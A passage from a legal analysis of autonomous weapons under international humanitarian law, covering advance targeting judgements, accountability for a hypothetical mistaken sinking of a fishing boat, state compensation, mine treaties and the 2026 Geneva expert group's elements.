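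She could instead divide the month into thirty one-day missions, reviewing the evidence afresh and reactivating the boat for each. The boat would need a working radio link and would have to disarm itself whenever the day's permission ran out. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link. Schmitt and Thurnher expect jamming to be one of the main reasons armed forces adopt autonomous weapons, so the safeguard would disarm the boat in the very situation for which a navy wanted it.

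### Making the judgements beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the targeting rules require subjective judgement, and in 2013 they doubted that machines would be able to make such judgements in the foreseeable future. They deny that this makes autonomous weapons unlawful. They argue that people can make the judgements earlier, first when they program limits on how much doubt and civilian harm are acceptable, and again when a commander decides whether those limits suit a particular battle. The machine then only checks whether it has reached a limit. If a limit is wrong for the circumstances and the commander cannot adjust it, she should not use the weapon.

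They compare these limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell human forces when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law. They also object to demanding more from machines than from people. The law has only ever required commanders to be reasonable, not perfect.

This argument succeeds for judgements about value. The proportionality rule does not require a commander to choose the exchange rate in the last few seconds, and a rate chosen calmly in an office may be better than one chosen under fire. A more capable machine would still need a rate, so the choice would still have to be made.

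The case for deciding in advance is much weaker for judgements about facts. On Monday a commander can decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive for sinking a submarine, but she cannot know who will be moored next to it on Thursday. The autonomous boat can apply her limit only if it can reliably find that out.

Schmitt and Thurnher concede much of this. They call time a critical issue and say that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since the weapon was last programmed. So on long missions they are closer to the ICRC than their general conclusions suggest. They and the ICRC still disagree about the standard a commander must meet. A commander who foresees a 13 per cent chance of a mistaken strike seems to fail the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike comply with the law. Under a test of reasonableness she might pass, if the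 target was important enough and no safer weapon was available.

Wood uses an invented case to show that the law might require an attacker to use an imperfect machine, not just permit it. An enemy headquarters in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it would kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood assumes that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths, which would make both the bomb and the drone proportionate. But because the attacker has to minimise civilian harm, the bomb becomes unlawful once the drone is available.

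One might object that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, while the drone singles her out and shoots her. Wood answers that the principle of distinction governs the attacks people make, and that the commander directs both weapons at the headquarters. In Wood's view, the drone cannot attack anyone because it is not an agent and only carries out a process that the commander started.

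Wood and the ICRC therefore agree that the attack is a human act, but disagree about what the human is attacking. Wood sees one attack, on the headquarters, and considers the cleaner's death incidental. The ICRC treats each selection of a person or object as a separate attack. On that view, a commander who knows that the drone will select cleaners is knowingly attacking civilians.

Wood probably has the better practical argument, because it would be strange for a law meant to protect civilians to favour the bomb over the drone. But his example assumes the facts that are hardest to establish. His commander already knows how many civilians the drone will kill, while a real one would have to estimate this from tests, perhaps run in a building with fewer brooms and better light than the target. Wood also assumes a limit of twenty deaths, though the law doesn't set a number. A better option than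 either might be to attack at night, if most of the civilian staff have gone home.

### Restraint beyond the law

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. They argue that something important would still be lost, namely the soldier's ability to decide not to shoot. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to.

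Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". Killing the man would have been lawful, and a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that with such machines, armies would always use all the force the law permits, where people now use it selectively. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene when a weapon engages its target.

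Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion to try to avoid the familiar reply that soldiers also feel anger, fear and hatred, and sometimes kill people whom the law protects. They argue that as long as a person makes the final decision, the outcome remains open and the target can hope to be spared, even if only on a whim.

This argument only partly works. Some whims are cruel, and a person killed on one gains nothing from having had a chance of being spared. If the aim is to save lives, we need to know how often soldiers spare lawful targets compared with how often they kill unlawfully, and we can't learn that from Orwell's story. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument could fail if machines greatly reduced death and suffering.

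The argument also matters more for weapons aimed by someone who can see the person targeted, as Orwell could. An officer who launches a missile at a radar contact fifty miles away sees nobody, so replacing that missile with an autonomous boat would remove little restraint at the moment of attack. Giving machines the guns that sailors now aim at small boats from close range would remove much more.

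People could build some restraint into a machine, since they are free to set limits stricter than the law. A navy might program its boats never to fire on a retreating enemy vessel, although the law of war allows such attacks. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that such machines would weaken their case but see few signs that states plan to build them.

A programmed limit covers only situations that people anticipated, and probably nobody would have written a rule to spare a soldier because he was holding up his trousers as he ran, as Orwell's was. A system trained on many examples of human restraint might spare him without a specific rule. Its users would have to accept that it would sometimes let an enemy go when they wanted it to fire, and that they could not always predict when.

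## Who answers for an unlawful killing if the machine has no intent?

Suppose a navy sends an autonomous boat to patrol off an enemy coast for a week. Its target profile describes the enemy's fast attack craft, which are small and approach the fleet at more than 25 knots. On the fourth night, a fishing boat with six people aboard races for harbour ahead of a storm. The software classifies the fishing boat as an attack craft, and the autonomous boat sinks it, killing four of the people aboard.

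Nobody wanted to kill them, which matters in criminal law because a war crime requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind, as well as a forbidden act. Only individuals can commit war crimes, as the Geneva Graduate Institute points out, so a prosecutor has to prove that a person, rather than the boat, had that state of mind.

The sinking may not even be unlawful, since the law of war tolerates some honest mistakes. If somebody failed to take a feasible precaution, such as finding out when the fishing fleet would be at sea, that would breach IHL, but it wouldn't be enough for a war crime. Neither of the main treaties makes a failure to take precautions a crime in itself, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

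### The act and the state of mind

Those two treaties are Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under the protocol, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if it kills or seriously injures someone, whereas the Rome Statute requires only that the attack be directed at civilians, even if every shot misses. Four people died in the fishing case, but a prosecutor relying on the protocol would have to prove that the accused's conduct caused those deaths, which could be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the software fired.

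A bigger difficulty is that nobody directed an attack at civilians in the ordinary sense. What happened looks more like an indiscriminate attack, which hits military targets and civilians without distinguishing between them. Both treaties make it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm (the Rome Statute says "clearly excessive"), but neither has a separate crime for an attack that fails to distinguish. International courts have sometimes dealt with this by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in the *Ntaganda* case. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers this an awkward fit, because the crime of attacking civilians involves aiming at them, which an indiscriminate attack does not.

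The Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I also require different states of mind. Article 30 of the Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Article 85(3) of the Protocol uses "wilfully" instead. Under the ICRC's commentary, this includes recklessness (accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it) but not ordinary negligence. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted the crime in the same way.

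For a charge of attacking civilians, assuming that the prosecutor can prove everything else, this gives the following results:

| What the accused thought about harm to civilians | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was practically certain of it | Guilty | Guilty |
| Foresaw a risk and unjustifiably took it | Guilty, on the usual reading | Probably not guilty |
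| Should have foreseen the risk but didn't | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Could not have foreseen it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Lawyers mostly disagree about the third row. Many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Some argue that the Rome Statute covers a related idea from continental European law, dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees the harm and accepts it. According to the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, Bo argued in 2021 that even this lower standard could be too high in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what the people can know.

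Recklessness is also not enough for the crime of causing excessive civilian harm. Both treaties require the attacker to know that the attack will cause such harm, so a commander who only suspects it will has not committed this crime under either.

National law can be stricter. The United States has joined neither treaty, but its military law punishes reckless and culpably negligent acts that cause an unlawful death. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons*, also cites Azerbaijan and the Netherlands as countries where a person can commit a war crime through negligence. But soldiers are immune from ordinary prosecution for violence that complies with IHL, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the sinking violated it.

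### What the engineer and the official knew

Two years before the war, an engineer tested the boat's recognition software. She found and reported that in heavy seas it classified about one fishing boat in thirty as an attack craft. She didn't know that there would be a war, or that anybody would send the boat to a fishing ground, so it is hard to see what crime she committed.

Suppose instead that she hid the figure so that her company would win the contract. This is much worse, and it may be fraud, but it is still difficult to call it a war crime. The obvious charge is aiding and abetting, but Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and her purpose was to sell boats. The charge also requires a crime that she helped with, and so far we haven't found one. Finally, a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, and the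 conflict had not begun when she hid the figure.

Bo and colleagues note that the last problem might disappear if developers update the software during the fighting. An engineer who learns that the software has sunk a fishing boat, and releases the same version the next day, knows much more than the first engineer did. It would still be hard to prove that she wanted to help anyone commit a crime. She may also be hard to identify, because several teams or companies may have written parts of the software at different times.

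A year before the war, an official carried out the boat's legal review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. He read the test report and approved the boat for open water. If he also warned in the manual against using it near fishing grounds in heavy seas, he did his job well and made it much harder for a commander who ignored the manual to claim she knew of no risk.

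If he never opened the annex containing the figure, he was careless, and carelessness is not a war crime under either treaty. The lawyer Paola Gaeta has suggested how such officials might be prosecuted. The duty to review weapons falls on states, but if it also binds the individuals who carry out the reviews, a serious breach might be criminal. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, lists this as an unanswered question. She also wrote that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system, so the answers about all four people are predictions.

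### What the commander and the operator knew

Suppose the commander who activated the boat on Monday had read the warning in the manual, and an intelligence officer had told her the fishing fleet would be out from Wednesday in bad weather. She thought an accident was possible but sent the boat for the full week because a shorter patrol would have meant more work. She was probably reckless, so she could be guilty under Additional Protocol I if a court treats the attack as one on civilians. Under the Rome Statute she would probably be acquitted, because she did not want the deaths and was not practically certain of them.

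Her position might change if she had used more boats. In the earlier example, a thirty-day patrol had about a 13 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike. If she sends fifty boats on such patrols, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them hits a civilian vessel is over 99.9 per cent. On a literal reading of Article 30, she could then be "aware" that such a strike will occur in the ordinary course of events. But that reading would also make a war criminal of anyone who runs a long bombing campaign, since some bombs always miss. A court would more likely ask what she knew about this particular attack.

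If she had never opened the manual, her ignorance would protect her from conviction for a war crime under either treaty, though her navy could discipline her. This seems perverse, because the more careful officer in the first version risks prison. A court could reduce the problem by refusing to believe that an experienced officer knew nothing, or by treating deliberate ignorance as acceptance of the risk.

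The law also has to decide how much a commander needed to know about the weapon. Some of the experts Bo and colleagues consulted thought she needs to understand its likely effects in normal use. Others wanted her to have more technical knowledge of how it reaches its results. The first view is more realistic, since a commander cannot check everyone else's work and has to assume that the engineer and the official acted in good faith.

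On Thursday night, the supervising operator is watching six boats. His screen shows "attack craft, 96 per cent", and he has twelve seconds to cancel the strike. If he sees nets on the deck and lets the strike go ahead, he knows enough to have a guilty mind. A guilty act is harder to establish, because he only failed to cancel the strike, and the treaties describe war crimes as things people do, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack.

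Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches, the protocol's most serious war crimes, when they result from such a failure. Bo points to Article 57 as a source of that duty. It requires an attacker to suspend an unlawful attack, and some lawyers apply it to the people carrying out the attack. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because its drafters could not agree on one. So the operator who saw the nets might be guilty under Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute, this time because the two treaties treat omissions differently.

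He must also have been able to stop the attack. If an enemy was jamming the link, or if twelve seconds was too short to find the nets on a grainy picture, he could not have done his duty. If he trusted the machine because it had been right the last two hundred times, he was negligent at most. People tend to trust automated systems too much and check them too little, so this may be the most likely case.

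In that version, the engineer reported the error, the official put a weak warning in the manual, the commander relied on the manual, and the operator relied on the screen. Four people died, but nobody committed a war crime under either treaty.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

Lawyers often try to solve this with command responsibility, under which superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their command. The doctrine appeals to them because it has a lower threshold for mens rea. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it's enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures against them. The commander who never read the manual seems to fit this description.

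But command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime. If a sailor on a crewed patrol boat shoots fishermen for sport, and his captain had heard him boast about doing it before, the sailor is guilty of a war crime and the captain may be guilty of failing to stop him. If software fires the gun instead, no subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot act wilfully, so the commander failed to prevent an accident.

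Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers do compare an autonomous weapon with a subordinate. A commander can be liable for a subordinate's crime only if she has effective control over the subordinate, and these lawyers might find such control where she can watch the boat constantly, change its instructions and switch it off. Even then, the boat has committed no crime because it has no intent, and the commander has nobody to punish.

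Crootof also asks what would count as a warning. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". If one of the navy's boats sank a fishing boat in March, that should probably put commanders on notice about the other forty-nine, because boats running the same software are likely to share the fault. One sailor's crime, by contrast, is weak evidence about the next sailor. But a commander who has read the March report and activates her boat anyway may be reckless herself, in which case the prosecutor can charge her directly and doesn't need command responsibility.

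Command responsibility still applies when the subordinate is human. If an operator deliberately lets autonomous boats sink fishermen's vessels, a commander who knows and does nothing may be held responsible for the operator's crimes.

### Crimes that need a purpose

Some crimes require more than intent to do the act. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, a person commits genocide only if he acts with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so reckless killing does not qualify, however many people die.

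Suppose an autonomous boat sinks only vessels from one ethnic minority because their traditional hull looks like an attack craft on radar. The pattern of deaths wouldn't show that anybody wanted to destroy the group, even if it looked like genocide. But if an admiral chose that hull as the target profile because he wanted to destroy the minority, he could be guilty of genocide even though he never selected an individual victim, and the boat's lack of intent would not be a defence.

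In both cases the purpose must be a person's. Autonomy could make that purpose easier to prove, since someone has to put the target profile into the machine and may leave a record of why. It could also hide the purpose, if the admiral gives a plausible military reason for choosing the hull and the engineers who enter it into the profile believe him. The engineers would not share his purpose merely because their work served it.

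The same approach applies to crimes that require other purposes, such as spreading terror among civilians. A swarm of armed boats outside a harbour may terrify residents, but the crime depends on the purpose of the people who sent the boats.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Crootof describes Sparrow as arguing that nobody should develop or use autonomous weapons, because it would be unethical to hold anyone liable for what such weapons do.

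The first half of this argument is convincing for the ordinary version of the fishing case. Imprisoning the operator because he was the last person in the chain would be unjust, and there is a real danger of that happening. Bo describes studies of aviation accidents in which people still blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

Crootof accepts that convicting people in such cases would be unjust but rejects the ban. She argues that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether somebody could go to prison for what it does. Nobody thinks cruise missiles are unlawful because one may malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being guilty. But Sparrow could answer that his argument is ethical and that the law may be wrong.

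Someone always chose to use the weapon, and *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, suggests that this person may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. That person is the first to investigate, but choosing to use a weapon is not the same as choosing to kill fishermen with it, so the choice alone doesn't prove guilt. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a person who causes an attack is legally responsible only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. A commander who knew about the fleet can therefore be held responsible, at least under Additional Protocol I, but choosing to use the weapon doesn't make a commander responsible if they reasonably relied on the manual.

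Keeping a person in control of the weapon also does not guarantee that someone will be guilty of an unlawful killing. A well-trained operator might make an informed decision to let the boat attack, and he would not be guilty of anything if it still hit the wrong vessel.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that this gap already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who fires at a vehicle because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be a bus. Heller argues that autonomous weapons should worry us only if they leave more killings unpunished than soldiers do, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes. If they do, that is a good argument for using them, but it doesn't close the gap in accountability.

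Bo disputes his comparison. We lack good figures for how often soldiers misidentify targets, so nobody can show that machines do better. She also points out that people and machines often make these mistakes together. She cites a *+972* magazine report on Lavender, Israeli software that recommended people as targets in Gaza. One source said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it is artificial to ask whether the officer or the software made the error. Bo therefore wants the law to examine everyone's part in the decision, and not to treat unpunished mistakes as an inevitable part of war.

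Her three gaps from 2022 are more precise than Sparrow's single one. The first is uncertainty over whether failing to stop an attack is a crime, the second is the lack of a crime of indiscriminate attack, and the third is uncertainty over whether taking a known risk is enough for criminal liability. All three existed before autonomous weapons, but they matter more now because people will increasingly supervise weapons instead of firing them, and will more often take risks they only partly understand.

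States could close all three gaps by changing criminal law. They could agree that operators commit an unlawful attack if they can stop it but don't, define the missing crime, and accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt everywhere. The operator who saw the nets and the commander who knew about the fleet would then be guilty under both treaties. The engineer who reported the error and the operator who trusted the screen would still be innocent.

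To hold careless people responsible as well, states would have to punish negligence. Crootof thinks that most proposals for extending command responsibility to machines would in effect do this, as would Geoffrey Corn's idea of "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who buy a weapon answer for its foreseeable failures. She objects that lethal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then choose cases for political reasons, and a conviction would lose its stigma. She also doubts that states could justify punishing carelessness with one kind of weapon and not with others.

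This seems too pessimistic. States could limit the crime to gross negligence, such as sending out an armed boat without opening its manual. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on an order to kill wounded enemies, though nobody had given such an order. In *United States v Kick* (1979), an American military court saw a special need to punish simple negligence in the armed forces because careless acts there are so dangerous. Neither case destroyed the law of war crimes. But Crootof is right that a new crime would not cover a true accident, and it shouldn't, because punishing people who took every reasonable care would only deter them from going to war.

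One reason to be unhappy with that result, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), is that punishment can deter others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. The organization argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees enough accountability for individuals involved in using fully autonomous weapons. But if no one is guilty, condemning someone would only give the fishermen's families a scapegoat.

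### What the state owes

Other answers lie outside criminal law. The main one is that the state that sent the boat is responsible. Under articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. This requires no individual culprit and generally no proof that anyone intended harm.

Attribution to the state is fairly easy in the fishing case, because a navy is an organ of the state, and the state answers for the navy's conduct even if the commander exceeded her orders. Crootof thinks the state would be responsible whether we compare the boat to a weapon or to a soldier. Bo and colleagues are more cautious, because the law doesn't specify how much human conduct an attributable act must involve. The commander's decision to activate the boat seems to be enough.

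If the engineer worked for a private company, her conduct is attributable to the state only when she acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopted her conduct as its own. Otherwise the state answers for its own failures, such as an inadequate legal review. If the state bought the boat from another country, that country could also be responsible for knowingly helping with an unlawful act, though lawyers disagree about whether it must have intended to help.

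State responsibility suits failures that many people share. The engineer's figure was in an annex, the official shortened it to a vague warning, and nobody told the operator about heavy seas. The navy as a whole can have failed to take feasible precautions even if none of these people committed a crime.

A state can be responsible without a guilty mind, but it must still have breached an obligation. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the boat made an error that nobody could have foreseen, the state may not have breached any obligation, and there may be no remedy. Bo and colleagues describe the law on this kind of unintended harm as unsettled.

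State responsibility is also hard to enforce. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault, and according to Crootof, nobody on the ship or in the navy was publicly punished.

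### Paying the families

Crootof finds hope in that case because the United States had offered compensation shortly after the attack, so perhaps it was willing to pay but not to accept the accusation of a crime. She therefore proposes the term "war torts". In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. A war tort would be a serious violation of IHL for which the state has to pay. The same act could also be a war crime if somebody had the necessary state of mind.

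Crootof's 2016 proposal mostly gives a name and a procedure to duties that states already have, because the law of state responsibility requires full reparation for unlawful acts. The fishermen's families would receive money if the navy had failed to take precautions, but perhaps not after a true accident. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, so the families could claim without proving wrongdoing.

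The later proposal is better for victims, whose loss is the same in either case and who will rarely have access to the navy's records. It might also make states more careful by giving them a financial reason to avoid harm that the law permits. But it would be new law that states would have to agree to. Some already pay voluntarily. A 1942 American law allows compensation for damage that US forces cause abroad, though it excludes many combat claims. States can accept paying allies' citizens for traffic accidents much more easily than paying an enemy's citizens during a war.

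Compensation also has a weakness, which Crootof identifies when she argues against punishing negligence. She quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". A rich state could decide to pay the price and treat it as part of the cost of running the boats. The settlement for Flight 655 came to about $213,000 for each person killed. If we double that to allow roughly for inflation, four deaths would cost about $1.7 million, not much more than the estimated $1.2 million value of one Corsair.

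## What limits does the law place on the weapon itself?

Compensation and prosecution come after people have died. The law can also act much earlier, by regulating how states build weapons. Governments did this with sea mines more than a century ago, because nobody can order a mine not to explode once it is in the water.

### Mines that disarm themselves

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, and many broke loose. The drifting mines kept killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the war, although China had not taken part. In 1907 governments agreed on the eighth Hague Convention, whose first article sets three rules for how mines and torpedoes must be built. A moored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A contact mine without a mooring must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A torpedo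 must become harmless if it misses.

These rules call for hard constraints that engineers could build without computers. The cable of a moored mine is under tension, so a spring can disconnect the firing mechanism when the cable goes slack. This safeguard responds only to a change in the mine's own condition, so it doesn't have to distinguish a fishing boat from a battleship. The duty falls on the state that lays the mine, which fits the later view that the law binds states and people, "not machines".

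Article 2 of the same convention instead depends on the navy's purpose. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships. Testing a mine can show whether it disarms when its cable breaks, but not why the navy laid it, and a navy can nearly always claim a second object. France and Germany also refused to accept the article.

Rules about construction have weaknesses too. The 1907 rules cover only contact mines, and by 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines, which explode without being touched. Even contact mines don't always comply. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Turkish navy divers disarmed a mine that had drifted close to the Bosphorus. Russia and Ukraine each blamed the other for the drifting mines.

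The one-hour rule for drifting mines would also suit armed uncrewed boats well. A boat that has lost its radio link is much like a drifting mine after the ship that laid it has left, and a treaty could require the boat to disarm an hour after losing the link. An enemy could still disarm the boat by jamming the link, but would have to keep jamming for an hour, which is much harder than interrupting the signal for a moment.

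### One mine in a thousand

The technical annex to Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1996, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At most 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

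If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still be live after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup may fail in no more than one in a hundred of the remaining mines (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). This assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently, but a bad batch of electronics could disable both.

This is one of the few rules in the law of war that give engineers a number to design for, but meeting that number solves only part of the problem. For the first 30 days, a mine that works perfectly will kill anybody who steps on it, including a child. After 120 days, a farmer may know that only about one in a hundred of the mines left in his field is live, but not which ones, so somebody still has to clear the whole field.

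The protocol also had wide exceptions. Armies could keep hand-laid mines that did not self-destruct if they fenced, marked and monitored the minefield. States could also take up to nine more years to meet some technical standards.

Many governments wanted to ban landmines but could not get consensus in the CCW. Canada invited them to negotiate elsewhere, and in December 1997 they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* explains that landmines cannot distinguish a civilian from a combatant, stay dangerous after a war, and are slow and expensive to clear. More than 160 countries have accepted the ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

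The Ottawa treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, even those with excellent timers. This makes breaches easier to prove. Under the 1996 rules, an inspector would have to test many mines to show that more than 10 per cent fail, whereas under the ban, finding a hidden stockpile is usually enough.

The treaty bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which effectively outlawed one simple kind of autonomous weapon. It still allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

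However, a state can leave a treaty that bans a weapon. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the Ottawa treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. In a March 2026 report for Reuters, Le Poidevin described the withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group in Geneva spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament office lists a draft of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report (UNODA, 2026). States made large cuts before adopting the final text, so delegates' statements to the United Nations meeting a week later are a better guide to the result than the drafts.

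The elements start by describing the weapons they cover. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this description hours before the adoption. Whether a system is covered depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended or what it mainly does. A manufacturer therefore cannot keep an armed boat from being covered by calling it a surveillance boat.

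The chair also explained what counts as a "specific group of targets", which the description treats differently. If a commander identifies three particular missile boats and sends an uncrewed boat to attack them, she has chosen the group herself, so the description apparently doesn't apply. But if she tells it to attack any missile boat of that type, the software determines which boats to attack, and the description does apply.

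On prohibitions, the summary by in den Bosch mentions only that IHL applies, with "related prohibitions". According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft specifically prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. This prohibition probably survived, since France's delegate said the final text contained clear prohibitions and didn't list this one among its gaps. But it adds little, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

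On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He told the United Nations meeting that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

The central requirement, as the American delegate worded it, is for "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to put "human" before both nouns. When the word applies only to "judgment", a state could argue that software may supply the control. But France's delegate said the text reaffirmed that humans exercise control. Italy's delegate said they could do so "directly or indirectly", which would presumably allow a commander to exercise control through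 settings chosen before the mission.

The draft also listed ways to put control into practice. According to Human Rights Watch, these included restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements; an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

Delegates gave different impressions of how much of this list remained. In den Bosch said the final text specified how people exercise control and judgement, and Italy's delegate said it had measures that made these ideas concrete. But Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them. These statements don't show whether states kept all the restrictions on targets, area, duration and number of engagements. The group's 2023 report had already stated that countries should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of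 operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

These restrictions would have different effects. In the earlier example, shortening the thirty-day patrol to a day cuts the chance of a mistaken strike from about 13 per cent to less than half a per cent. Limiting the boat to one strike leaves the chance of a first mistake almost unchanged, but someone has to review what happened before the boat can make a second. As Human Rights Watch described it, though, the draft listed kinds of restriction without specifying amounts, so a navy that set a limit of ninety days and forty strikes might have complied.

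The rule that only a human may change the mission parameters seems to have been dropped on the last night. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate was still explaining how she understood a subparagraph on mission parameters. After the adoption, France's delegate listed limits on a system's ability to modify its parameters among the elements that were missing. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

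That loss matters because a commander can assess only the mission she has set. If the boat is allowed to extend its own search area when it finds nothing to attack, it could end up among ferries she did not consider in her assessment.

### What Türkiye put on record

Türkiye joined the consensus, but on conditions that show the elements may add little to existing law. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, only reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would review new weapons under its own obligations, not Article 36. The delegate also refused to treat the wording as evidence of customary law and called the text a "technical reference".

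Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which an outside inspector might need to check whether a weapon's limits work.

Türkiye understood the subparagraph on parameters to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Letting a boat steer around a rock is uncontroversial, but self-protection could include shooting at people who approach the boat, which policing law would normally forbid when no human life is in danger.

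Türkiye was franker than most, but others share its view of the text. An article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, describes the group's final report as doing little more than repeating existing IHL. Still, a text can be useful without creating duties. If a navy sent out a boat with no limit on where or for how long it could operate, lawyers could ask why the navy had ignored measures its own government had helped to formulate. Türkiye's statement looks like an attempt to avoid such questions.

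### Should weapons be allowed to target people?

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording comes almost directly from the Ottawa treaty. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars. Earlier versions of the group's text, including the one from December 2025, had contained this restriction.

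The ICRC's main reason for the ban is that these weapons are likely to attack people who are wounded or surrendering. Another is that police might start using them, and a weapon triggered by a human shape can hardly detect when shooting is the last resort. Armed groups might also obtain or modify the weapons. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office similarly warned that criminal organisations could get them, Anews reports.

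Together, the two rules would allow a crewless boat to search for enemy submarines but not for men in a skiff. They would also rule out targeting a fishing boat that scouts for the enemy, since only its use makes it a military objective. The ban would not protect the crew of a frigate, because a weapon whose target profile describes the ship would still be allowed to sink it with two hundred people on board.

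A sailor's legal status can change much faster than a frigate's, which is one reason to treat people and vessels differently. An engineer can also check what a target profile contains without first deciding whether an attack is proportionate.

The strongest case against the ban is that it could sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. In Wood's example of the enemy headquarters, the ban would forbid the armed drone and leave the deadlier bomb legal. A supporter of the ban could reply that a weapon built for one careful raid can be sold to somebody less careful. The disagreement is partly about how people would use the weapons, which the example can't show.

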